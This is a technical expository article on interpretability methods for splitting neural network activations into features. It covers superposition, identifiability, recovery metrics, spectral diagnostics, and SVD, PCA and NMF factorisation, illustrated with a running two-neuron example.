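# Recovering Features from Neural Network Activations When Few Concepts Are Active: Direct Methods and Dictionary Learning

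## What it means to split an activation into features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its output. A network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation. In a language model, a layer computes one activation for each token (a word or piece of a word). An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and in large language models d is in the thousands. Researchers call the individual numbers neurons. Interpreting neurons one at a time often fails because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

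The usual remedy is to look for directions in the space instead of single neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a direction of its own, and the activation is a weighted sum of those directions. For a picture of a dog, to take the example that Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek give in *Decomposing Activations into Features* (2023), the sum might contain some dog fur, a patch of grassy texture and part of a dog's nose. In symbols:

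$$a = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + \dots + c_n f_n + e = Fc + e$$

Here a is the activation. Each f_j is a feature, a direction of length 1 that represents a concept, and its coefficient c_j measures how strongly the concept is present. The matrix F, whose columns are the n features, is the dictionary, and the list of coefficients c is the code. The error e contains noise and anything the features don't account for. Some coefficients may be zero on a given input, and k is the number that are nonzero. A researcher starts with N activations, collected by running inputs through the network, and knows neither F nor any of the codes.

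Only the step from coefficients to activation has to be linear, and the coefficients can depend on the input in very complicated ways, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). This linear description is an approximation. Some quantities in language models lie along curves, and some concepts take up several dimensions, according to the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

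A layer with two neurons (d = 2) is enough to show most of the difficulties. Suppose its features are f1 = (1, 0) and f2 = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 and are about 53 degrees apart. An input with coefficients 2 and 1 produces the activation 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both features, while the second responds only to f2.

### Few in total, few at a time

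An activation can be made of "few" features in two senses. The layer may have few features in total, so that n is at most d. Or, however many features the layer has, only a few may be active on a given input, so that k is small. Either can be true without the other, as the following cases show for a layer with d = 100.

| | Few active per input | Many active per input |
|---|---|---|
| **Few in total (n ≤ d)** | n = 40, k = 3 | n = 40, k = 35 |
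| **Many in total (n > d)** | n = 2,000, k = 3 | n = 2,000, k = 80 |

With n = 40 features in d = 100 dimensions, the directions can be linearly independent. If they are, each activation has exactly one code, however many features are active, and anyone who knows the directions can compute it by linear algebra. With n = 2,000 features, the directions must be linearly dependent, so every activation has infinitely many codes, and only the knowledge that few features are active can single one out. Even that knowledge is not enough when k = 80 features are active, because once n exceeds d and k exceeds d/2, some pairs of different codes with k active features give the same activation. Knowing the true directions would then not be enough to recover the code.

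Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek distinguished between having few features in total and having many, and sorted existing methods accordingly. They assigned matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition (SVD), principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the first case and sparse autoencoders to the second. Their question is close to one Olah (2023) had raised a few weeks earlier in *Distributed Representations*, which separates "composition" from "superposition". Hänni and colleagues left open which case real networks fall into and proposed experiments to find out. They wrote more about the case of few features in total because they thought the other was already well represented in the field's discussions.

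### Superposition

Researchers came to focus mainly on the case of many features with few active at a time because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks that had to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. In one setting, the network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually zero, the network kept more than two, with some interference between them.

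A small calculation by Shi and colleagues shows how sparsity helps features share a dimension. Take two features, each independently equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a single neuron that computes c1 − c2. A decoder that takes the positive part of the neuron as c1 and the negative part as c2 is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05, this decoder explains about 95% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder explains 50% for any p. The rarer the features are, the more accurately a non-linear decoder can recover them from a shared dimension.

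A layer can hold many more features than it has neurons if few of them are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) that a suitably designed layer can hold n features, k of them active, with a width of order k² log n, even if a fixed linear readout has to extract every feature. With non-linear decoding, older results from compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) reduce the width to order k log(n/k). Either way, n can grow exponentially with the width, which is useful for language models because text surely contains more concepts than a layer has neurons. But these results only prove that such an arrangement exists. They leave open whether training finds it, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how closely their small networks resemble real ones.

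A neuron that responds to more than one feature is not proof of superposition. In the running example, the first neuron responds to both f1 and f2, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features.

Adding a third direction, f3 = (−0.6, 0.8), puts the example into superposition. Now f2 = 1.2·f1 + f3, so the activation (0.6, 0.8) has two exact codes, (0, 1, 0) with one active feature and (1.2, 0, 1) with two. Preferring the shorter code is an assumption about the network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) starts from this assumption. It postulates that there are far more features than dimensions, that at most k of them are active on any input, and that their directions are spread out well enough for the activation to determine the code.

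### Why a good reconstruction settles little

Return to two features in two dimensions, and suppose that some method has found a dictionary that rebuilds every activation perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. For any invertible n × n matrix M,

$$Fc = (FM)(M^{-1}c)$$

so the dictionary FM, with the codes M⁻¹c, gives exactly the same activations. In the example, the neuron axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild (2.6, 0.8) with coefficients 2.6 and 0.8. Their reconstruction error is zero, and so is that of f1 and f2.

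The network's behaviour does not necessarily single out one set of axes either. Elhage and colleagues note that one can apply an invertible matrix M to a word embedding (the vector that stands for a word) and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has quite different axes. Some layers have special axes, usually because an activation function acts on each neuron separately, but even in those layers features may not line up with neurons.

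An experiment in *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) shows how much is left undetermined. Networks with as many neurons as there were underlying variables were trained to classify synthetic data for which those variables were known. In every configuration, each run with ten random seeds, the networks recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear mix. In only one configuration did each variable get its own neuron, and this happened slowly. In that configuration, the variables were sparse and non-negative, and the network's outputs could not go below zero.

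More data alone would not help. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, construct a case in which an observer sees one of two symbols, u or v, each half of the time. Two explanations fit these frequencies. In the first, two equally common concepts each produce their own symbol. In the second, one concept is present three quarters of the time and produces u with probability 2/3 and v with probability 1/3, while the other is present the remaining quarter and always produces v. An observer who sees v should be certain which concept is present under the first explanation, but should consider both equally likely under the second.

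So every method has to bring in an assumption from outside, and the running example shows how differently the common ones behave:

- Orthogonality, the assumption of PCA, rules out the true answer, since f1 and f2 are not perpendicular.
- Non-negativity, the assumption of NMF, admits f1 and f2 if their coefficients are never negative, but it admits the neuron axes as well.
- Independence of the coefficients can separate the two. If c1 and c2 vary independently, the coefficients along the neuron axes, c1 + 0.6·c2 and 0.8·c2, do not.
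- Sparsity can separate them too. An input that contains only f2 needs one coefficient in the true dictionary and two along the axes.

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) treats several such methods as one factorisation problem with different constraints. K-means clustering is at one extreme, allowing each activation exactly one active feature. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) compared methods and found that PCA reconstructs activations best because its constraints are the loosest, K-means gives the sparsest codes, and NMF falls in between. Ranking methods by reconstruction error therefore favours the one with the loosest constraints, whether or not its directions are the true ones.

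There are two broad ways to use an assumption to split activations into features. A direct method computes the directions or the codes by factorisation, a statistical criterion or a solver that runs on each input, without training an overcomplete autoencoder. The other way is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reconstruct activations while few hidden units are active.

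### The direction a feature writes and the direction that reads it

Each f_j is a writing direction: raise the coefficient c_j by 1 and the activation moves by f_j. Getting the coefficient back out of an activation takes a reading direction b_j, chosen so that the dot product of b_j with a comes close to c_j. Shi and colleagues split what such a readout returns into signal, cross-talk and residual:

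$$b_i \cdot a = (b_i \cdot f_i)\,c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (b_i \cdot f_j)\,c_j + b_i \cdot e$$

The correct reading directions are b1 = (1, −0.75) and b2 = (0, 1.25), each perpendicular to the other feature's writing direction. On the activation (2.6, 0.8), they recover the true coefficients, 2 and 1. Reading with f1 and f2 themselves gives 2.6 and 2.2 instead. Because f1 and f2 overlap by 0.6, each of these readings also includes 0.6 times the other feature's coefficient.

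Garg and colleagues show that, in general, linear readout requires each feature's reading direction to be nearly perpendicular to the writing directions of the other features, but the writing directions need not be perpendicular to each other. They construct dictionaries where linear readout works even though all the writing directions are almost parallel and each feature's reading direction is almost perpendicular to its own writing direction. This construction depends on long vectors. If the reading and writing vectors both have length close to 1, each feature's two vectors have to point in nearly the same direction.

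An SAE's encoder weights give the reading directions, and its decoder weights give the writing directions. Garg and colleagues trace some confusion in the field to the question of which is the "true" feature. Detecting a concept requires the reading direction, while pushing the network towards the concept by adding to the activation requires the writing direction.

Adding f3 to the example makes exact linear reading impossible. A reading direction for f1 would have to be perpendicular to both f2 and f3, but the only such vector in the plane is zero. Finding the code therefore requires a non-linear procedure.

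### What counts as recovery

No method can recover the features exactly, because parts of their description are arbitrary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) identifies two such parts, the order of the features and their scale. For example, doubling the direction f1 and halving its coefficient c1 leaves every activation unchanged. Fixing every direction at length 1 settles the scale except for its sign, and requiring non-negative coefficients settles the sign too. Features are identifiable when the data determine them up to order and scale. Recovery up to an arbitrary linear mix, which Zhou and Klindt saw in all their configurations, is much weaker.

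To score a recovered dictionary against a known one, a researcher first has to decide which feature corresponds to which. Cosine matching pairs them one to one so as to maximise the average absolute cosine between partners:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{|f_j\cdot\hat f_{\pi(j)}|}{\|f_j\|\,\|\hat f_{\pi(j)}\|}$$

where the hats mark recovered directions and π runs over all pairings. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing efficiently. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does the same for coefficients. It replaces the cosine with the absolute correlation between true and recovered coefficients over the N activations, and a score of 1 means perfect recovery. Usage varies: Song, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Position* (2025), call the version with cosines MCC too.

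Cosine similarity and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can give the lower score to different features. When the neuron axes are matched to f1 and f2, the cosine similarities are 1 and 0.8, with an average of 0.9, so the error is in the second direction. If the coefficients are independent and have equal variance, the second recovered coefficient, 0.8·c2, correlates perfectly with c2, but the first, c1 + 0.6·c2, has a correlation of only 0.86 with c1. The MCC is therefore 0.93, and the error is in the first feature. The results differ because the axis (0, 1) is a perfect reading direction for f2 but a poor writing direction, while (1, 0) is a perfect writing direction for f1 but a poor reading direction.

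A dictionary can score above 0.9 with a direction 37 degrees off, so a high MCC calls for caution. The score is even more misleading when features occur together. If c1 and c2 have a correlation of 0.9, the MCC of the same wrong dictionary rises to 0.99. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found this effect in controlled tests, where correlated factors raised the MCC to as high as 0.97 for representations that still mixed them. They also found that codes unrelated to the truth score above zero when there are many codes and few samples. The score is roughly √(2·log(number of codes)/N), where N is the number of samples, so a thousand random codes scored on a hundred samples reach about 0.37.

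For a trained network, there is usually no known dictionary to score against, but researchers can learn a dictionary twice and match the two results with each other. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a prerequisite, because runs that disagree cannot all have found the true features. However, runs can agree without having found them. In the running example, PCA returns the same two perpendicular directions each time it is run on the same activations, but f1 and f2 are not perpendicular.

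## Judging whether a layer holds few features or many

Which methods suit a layer depends on whether its n features outnumber its d dimensions. The features are unknown at this stage, but an analyst can measure how many dimensions the activations occupy:

1. Collect N activations from a broad sample of inputs, with N many times larger than d.
2. Subtract the mean activation from each one, and stack the results as the rows of an N × d matrix.
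3. Compute the singular values of this matrix. Divided by √N, they give the standard deviations of the activations along d perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of greatest variation.
4. Plot these values in order (the spectrum) and look for a sharp drop.

A drop in the singular values can appear because every activation is a weighted sum of features. Without noise, activations built from n features vary along at most n directions, so at most n singular values are nonzero.

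Hänni and colleagues illustrate the few-feature case with a layer from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, that has d = 256. Other researchers had factorised its activations on chess positions into 36 features, a number they chose after trying several. Suppose the layer really has 36 features, with random directions and independent coefficients with a standard deviation of 1, and that noise adds 0.1 in every direction. Random-matrix theory then predicts that the activations' standard deviations along their principal components are between about 0.6 and 1.4 for the first 36 components and 0.1 for the other 220. With 2,000 such features, all 256 standard deviations lie between about 1.8 and 3.8, and there is no drop.

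A drop after the 36th value shows that the features span 36 dimensions, but not how many features there are. Two thousand features could share a 36-dimensional subspace, just as f1, f2 and f3 share a plane in the running example. The analyst can discard the other 220 dimensions, but still has to determine whether the remaining 36 hold few features or many.

Researchers often condense the spectrum into a single number, the effective rank:

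$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

where σ_i is the i-th singular value. It equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, but even weak noise inflates it. For 36 values of 1 and 220 values of 0.1, it is 139. Some researchers square the singular values first, which gives 50 for the same spectrum. Neither number is 36, so it is better to look at the plot. The ratio of each value to the next, which *Neural FOXP2* (2026) uses to measure a drop, is 10 after the 36th value and 1 everywhere else.

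### How the spectrum misleads

Noise hides any feature that varies less than the noise does. Even without noise, nonlinearity can make every singular value nonzero. Suppose a single quantity t drives all 256 neurons, and neuron i outputs t − b_i when t is above its threshold b_i, and zero otherwise. If the thresholds all differ and lie within the range of t, the activations trace a bent curve that spans all 256 dimensions, so one quantity produces 256 nonzero singular values.

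Rare features end up in the tail of the spectrum. A feature with coefficient 1 on one activation in 10,000, and 0 on the rest, has a standard deviation of 0.01. This is a tenth of the noise in the example above, even if the feature is obvious when it occurs. Shi and colleagues describe a study of networks trained on single-cell biology data in which SVD missed 99.8% of the features that sparse autoencoders had found. Its author took this as evidence of superposition, but SVD can also miss overlapping features when there are only a few, because singular vectors are perpendicular.

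A few huge values can have the opposite effect, making a layer that uses many directions look as if it uses very few. Transformers produce such values, called massive activations. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), there are typically fewer than ten, orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and they often occur at the first token, a full stop or a line break. If one activation vector in a thousand is a thousand times as long as the others, it accounts for 99.9% of the total squared length. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a token with a massive norm makes the activation matrix nearly rank one, and finds that the bound is tight in real models. This probably explains why *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) found the middle layers of an ordinary language model almost completely collapsed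 by a similar entropy measure.

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by dropping activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. They collected 10 million activations at each of several places in a model. A transformer layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which passes each token separately through a wide layer of neurons. Both blocks add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. The effective rank was around 90% of d for the residual stream and the MLP output, and around 60% for the attention output. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, even the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,500.

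Wang and colleagues also tested whether the tail contributes to the model's performance. They kept only the leading directions and measured how much this restored of the performance lost by zeroing the activation. Recovering 99% took 39% of the directions for the attention output but 97% for the residual stream, so the tail of the residual stream contains information that the model uses. The 90% figure does not hold for every model, though. In Qwen3-4B, they measured an effective rank of 990 for the residual stream, out of 2,560 dimensions.

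Even a perfectly measured full spectrum can't show whether the number of features n equals the dimension d or is much larger. If 2,000 unit feature directions are spread evenly through 256 dimensions, with independent coefficients of variance 1, the activations have variance 2,000/256 ≈ 7.8 in every direction. Activations made from 256 perpendicular features with coefficients of variance 7.8 have the same variance in every direction. The singular values are identical in both cases because they depend only on variances and covariances. Distinguishing the two cases requires other information, such as how often each coefficient is zero.

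### Choosing inputs on which few concepts vary

An analyst can also create the few-feature case by choosing inputs that differ in only a few concepts. Subtracting the mean activation removes any feature that has the same coefficient on every input, so only the concepts that vary count towards n.

Matched prompts take this furthest. Two prompts that begin "The parents" and "The parent" differ in grammatical number and little else. Subtracting one activation from the other gives

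$$a - a' = \sum_j (c_j - c'_j)\, f_j$$

and every feature with equal coefficients cancels. If only five features differ across a large set of such pairs, the matrix of differences has at most five nonzero singular values, apart from noise.

Restricting the inputs to one domain has a weaker effect. In Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 3,140 for the residual stream on a broad collection of Chinese text and 2,000 on code, a narrower domain. The rank on code is still far higher than a handful of concepts would produce.

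A layer's activations can have few large singular values because the prompts cover a narrow domain or because the sample is small. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 200 prompts through a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions and found only 57 to 63 singular values above a small threshold at the three layers it examined. But N centred activations have at most N − 1 nonzero singular values, so with one activation per prompt, at least 3,897 of the 4,096 would be zero whatever the model contained. Adding more prompts of the same kind and checking whether the count keeps rising would help show whether the sample or the domain is limiting it.

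Narrowing the inputs makes the analysis less general. It can't find features that stay constant on the chosen prompts, and it merges features that always change together. In the example above, the plural meaning and the final letter "s" change together, so the difference between the activations contains both. Labels may not apply to other inputs either. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment on the language model BERT in which people described one neuron by looking at the sentences that most strongly activated it. Three different collections of text led people to three confident but incompatible descriptions.

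### The experiments proposed in 2023

Hänni and colleagues listed several experiments that might show whether networks have few features or many. The most direct is to train a network, reset the weights into and out of one layer, and retrain only those weights. If SVD finds the same features both times and a sparse autoencoder doesn't, that is evidence for few features, and the reverse result is evidence for many. They proposed comparing the features by cosine similarity, but the retrained layer may contain the same neurons in a different order, which would make identical features look unrelated. Comparing the features' coefficients across inputs avoids this problem. No one appears to have published this experiment.

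A variant is to widen the layer when retraining it and check whether its most important features match those of the narrow one. No one seems to have done exactly this either, but work on transcoders comes close. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network trained to imitate one MLP block while the rest of the model stays fixed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders of different widths for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. At 32,000 units, 78% of the block's neurons had a close match in the transcoder. The share rose to 93% at 256,000 units and stayed about the same at a million. Wider transcoders therefore kept most of the original neurons and added other features. But a transcoder is trained to copy a block's output under a sparsity constraint, so it may not find the features the network itself would learn in a wider layer.

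Theory suggests that the way a model's loss (its error) changes with width could also help indicate how many features a layer holds. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that toy models have a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. Below this width, the loss depends only weakly on width, and above it the loss falls in inverse proportion to width. Shi and colleagues report that openly available language models fit an inverse law of this kind, which an earlier theory associates with strong superposition. This supports the presence of many features only indirectly, because it relies on the shape of a loss curve rather than a count of features.

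The proposal with the most related work is a filter that sets all but the m most active neurons in a layer to zero. Hänni and colleagues reasoned that if the filter forces each feature onto its own neuron, a filtered network can perform as well as an unfiltered one only when n is at most d. Other researchers have trained such networks for different purposes. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that a T5 language model with 64 active neurons per MLP block closely matched the ordinary version. In *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers* (2023), keeping 128 of 4,110 neurons improved a model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.46 to 9.26.

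In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small language models on children's stories, varying both the width and the filter. A model with 8 active neurons out of 8,192 per block performed about as well as an unfiltered model with 1,024, so the filtered model needed eight times as many neurons to match it. But the filtered model's neurons were much easier to interpret. Another language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which texts would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the filtered model, against 67% for an unfiltered model of the same width and 50% for guessing.

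By the 2023 reasoning, the first two results suggest few features and the third suggests many, but all three are weak evidence. A filtered network that performs as well as an unfiltered one could still represent features as combinations of 128 active neurons, so n could exceed d. If the filtered network performs worse, the cause may be that m is smaller than k, which hurts performance even when every feature has its own neuron.

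Hänni and colleagues also suggested training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations. Researchers have since done this often. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two runs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. A proposed companion test would build some random directions into the autoencoder and check whether training switches them off. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead kept all the directions at or near their random starting values, and almost none of the hidden units switched off. In one comparison, an autoencoder with nearly random directions explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for a fully trained one. Reconstructing activations from many sparse features is therefore weak evidence that the network has those features. But these autoencoders had no better directions available,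 and the proposed test, which mixes random directions with learned ones, seems not to have been run.

Both pictures may be partly right, so the last proposal is an autoencoder that exempts a few hidden units from the sparsity penalty. The exempt units might pick up a small set of features that are active most of the time, leaving the rest to the sparse units. Ordinary sparse autoencoders already develop some units that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these represent something real. But when *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) allowed 512 units to be active at once in an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, many units became dense and the features seemed less interpretable. No one appears to have varied the number of exempt units and measured whether the features become easier to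 interpret, which was the point of the proposal.

### The case for many features and the case for few

Language models handle a very large number of concepts, which is the first reason to think a layer holds many features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, describes dictionaries for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Shi and colleagues note that changing selected features altered the model's output in ways that matched the features' labels, and that the developers expected the full set of features to be orders of magnitude larger. The 34 million figure does not measure n, however, because whoever trains a dictionary chooses its size.

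Overlap between learned directions is also an unreliable guide to how many features a layer holds. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) penalised overlap among 65,536 autoencoder directions in Gemma 2 2B and then fine-tuned the model around them. This reduced the overlap without lowering accuracy on mathematical word problems.

Very specific concepts provide better evidence. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked which text activated each most strongly. The transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself in 76% of cases, and the neuron almost never did. These phrases therefore seem to have no neurons of their own, although 1,500 phrases are too few to outnumber the neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP block to imitate one of their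 sparse blocks and found about 150 sparse neurons mixed into each dense one. Their result shows that a dense block can store known features in superposition, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to this. The most direct evidence would be a list of features that outnumber a layer's dimensions and that a single decoder can read accurately. Shi and colleagues found no such evidence for any trained network.

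The case for few features has become stronger in 2026, mainly through work on circuits, the small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the choice and replaced all but the highest-ranked ones with their average values. Keeping about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons preserved the behaviour almost perfectly. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Because the prompts were matched pairs, this is a narrow few-feature case of the kind described above, and it is weak evidence about how many features the model uses on all text.

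Shabalin and Piotrowski's results cover ordinary text as well. In 13 transcoders, they looked for features whose reading and writing directions both matched those of a single neuron. These features were a small part of most dictionaries but made up over half of all feature activations in late layers, and they recurred across training runs much more reliably than the other features. But they are scarce in early layers, and a neuron that stands for one concept at its highest activations often responds to several at lower ones.

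*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how small changes at the start of Llama 3.1 8B propagate to the end, and found that only about seven of 4,096 directions survive a single pass. This result is about k rather than n. Different directions may survive for different inputs, so n could still be very large.

Some of the disagreement comes from not specifying the layer. An MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons but writes its output into 4,096 dimensions. If every neuron were a feature, the neurons would fall under the few-feature case, with n = d = 14,336. The block's output would contain the same 14,336 features in only 4,096 dimensions, so it would fall under the many-feature sparse case. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues also found that circuits built from the coordinates of MLP outputs had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from neurons.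 It therefore makes sense to try the neurons first inside an MLP block, but it is safer to assume many features in the residual stream on broad text.

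## Factorising activations: SVD, PCA and non-negative methods

When a layer, or a chosen set of inputs, seems to involve only a few features, the simplest way to look for them is to factorise the activations. Stack N activations as the rows of an N × d matrix A, choose a number of factors r, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

$$A \approx C F^\top$$

F is a d × r matrix with one candidate direction in each column, and C is an N × r matrix with one code in each row. Here r is the analyst's guess at n. The methods in this section all choose C and F to make the sum of squared differences between A and CFᵀ small, but they place different constraints on C and F.

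### The best fit with r factors

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the best fit that any r factors can give. It is easiest to picture as a series of steps:

1. Find the direction v1, of length 1, along which the activations' squared projections (a · v1)² have the largest total. The square root of that total is the first singular value, σ1.
2. Among the directions perpendicular to v1, find the one with the largest total and call it v2. Continue in the same way, each time perpendicular to all the earlier directions.
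3. Keep the first r directions as the columns of F.
4. Use the projections a · v1, a · v2 and so on as the code of activation a.

Software computes all the directions at once by factorising A as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the directions, Σ has the singular values on its diagonal, and UΣ contains the coefficients. Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the same procedure after subtracting the mean activation. Hänni and colleagues describe it as giving every activation one shared feature, the mean, and then decomposing what remains.

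By the Eckart-Young theorem of 1936, no other r factors approximate A more closely. The remaining squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. By Pythagoras, an activation's squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts inside and outside the chosen subspace. This total is fixed, so the subspace with the least error is the one that captures the most squared length across the activations. The theorem also implies that choosing the best directions one at a time still finds this subspace.

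But the theorem singles out only a subspace, not the axes within it. SVD's axes are perpendicular by construction.

The running example shows the consequence. Place f1 = (1, 0) and f2 = (0.6, 0.8) in a layer of 100 neurons, 98 of which are always zero, and let c1 and c2 be independent with variance 1. PCA finds two components with nonzero variance, so it identifies the right plane. Within the plane, the covariance matrix is

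$$f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the components, are 1.6 and 0.4. Multiplying f1 by this matrix gives f1 + 0.6·f2, and multiplying f2 gives 0.6·f1 + f2. Adding the two results gives 1.6·(f1 + f2), and subtracting them gives 0.4·(f1 − f2). The components are therefore the sum and the difference of the features, or (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89) at length 1.

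Neither component is a feature, but an analyst could easily mistake the second for one. Inputs with a lot of f1 and inputs with a lot of f2 are at opposite ends of it, which looks like a meaningful contrast. The components have an average cosine of 0.67 and an MCC of 0.71, worse than the raw neurons' 0.9 and 0.93.

Unequal variances help recover only one feature. If c1 has variance 4 and c2 has variance 1, the first component is 7 degrees from f1. The second must be perpendicular to the first, so it is 44 degrees from f2.

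### When PCA does return the features

PCA recovers the features themselves when the features are perpendicular, their coefficients are uncorrelated, and no two coefficients have the same variance. The covariance matrix is then the sum of var(c_j)·f_j f_jᵀ over all j, and each f_j is an eigenvector with eigenvalue var(c_j). Because the eigenvalues differ, each eigenvector is unique up to its sign. Noise of equal strength in every direction adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and does not change the eigenvectors.

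All three conditions matter. If two perpendicular, uncorrelated features have equal variances, the variance is the same in every direction of their plane, so the axes PCA returns depend on sampling noise. If their coefficients instead have a correlation of 0.5, the components are again the sum and the difference, with variances 1.5 and 0.5 times that of each feature. Independent component analysis can separate independent features of equal variance, provided at most one is Gaussian, because it uses more than variances and covariances.

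A trained network probably doesn't meet these conditions across a whole layer, and PCA has performed poorly on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys benchmark results in which PCA did worse than most baselines, including SAEs, both at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output towards them. PCA beat SAEs in some tests of locating where a model represents a given variable, but generally did worse than simple methods that learn from labelled examples.

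It is better to use SVD to find the subspace and another method to choose the axes. Hänni and colleagues describe two examples. Raghu and colleagues (2017) used SVD to reduce two layers to subspaces that kept 99% of the variance, then chose axes in each that correlated as strongly as possible with axes in the other. Working on an image classifier, Graziani and colleagues (2023) kept the singular directions but ranked them by the singular value multiplied by the average rate at which the output changed along that direction. A direction with little variance can then outrank one with a lot if the output depends on it enough. This changes which directions an analyst looks at, but they are still perpendicular.

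### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) drops the right angles and requires instead that no entry of C or F be negative:

$$\min_{C \ge 0,\; F \ge 0} \; \| A - C F^\top \|^2$$

where the double bars with the square denote the sum of squared entries. It needs activations that are themselves non-negative, such as the outputs of a ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Subtracting the mean would spoil this, so NMF works on the raw activations.

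Hänni and colleagues give two reasons for the non-negativity constraint. First, if a layer's outputs cannot be negative, a feature with negative entries could never be active alone, so it is doubtful that such a direction has a meaning of its own. Second, people tend to think of a concept as absent or present to some degree, so a negative amount of a concept such as dog fur is hard to interpret.

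A common way to compute NMF is to start from random positive matrices and apply multiplicative updates:

$$C \leftarrow C \odot \frac{AF}{C F^\top F}, \qquad F \leftarrow F \odot \frac{A^\top C}{F C^\top C}$$

Here ⊙ and the fraction bars act entry by entry. The numerator AF measures how strongly each activation overlaps each direction, and the denominator measures the same overlap for the current reconstruction. A coefficient grows if the reconstruction falls short along its direction and shrinks if it overshoots. The update multiplies each entry by a non-negative number, so no entry can become negative.

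If F already contains f1 and f2, the activation (2.6, 0.8) has overlaps of 2.6 and 2.2 with them. The starting code (1, 1) gives a reconstruction with overlaps of 1.6 and 1.6. The first update changes the code to (1.63, 1.38), the second changes it to (1.72, 1.29), and the sequence converges to the true code, (2, 1).

Finding C with F fixed is a convex problem, as is finding F with C fixed, so any local minimum is also a global one. Finding both together is much harder. Hänni and colleagues note that reaching the global minimum is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it for every matrix in time polynomial in the matrix's size. In practice, researchers accept a local minimum, and two runs from different starting points may return different factors. *An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning* (2023) adds that the factorisation itself is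 not unique, which is why NMF allows the neuron axes as a solution as well as f1 and f2.

### How the number of factors matters

An analyst who is unsure of r can start low with SVD and add factors later, because the first r directions stay the same, whereas NMF's earlier factors may change. Suppose half of the activations equal f1 and the other half equal f2. With one factor, both methods return (0.89, 0.45), the direction midway between the features. With two, SVD keeps that direction and adds (0.45, −0.89). NMF cannot keep it, because no second non-negative direction can be combined with it to rebuild both f1 and f2. Its two factors are instead f1 and some direction between f2 and the second neuron's axis.

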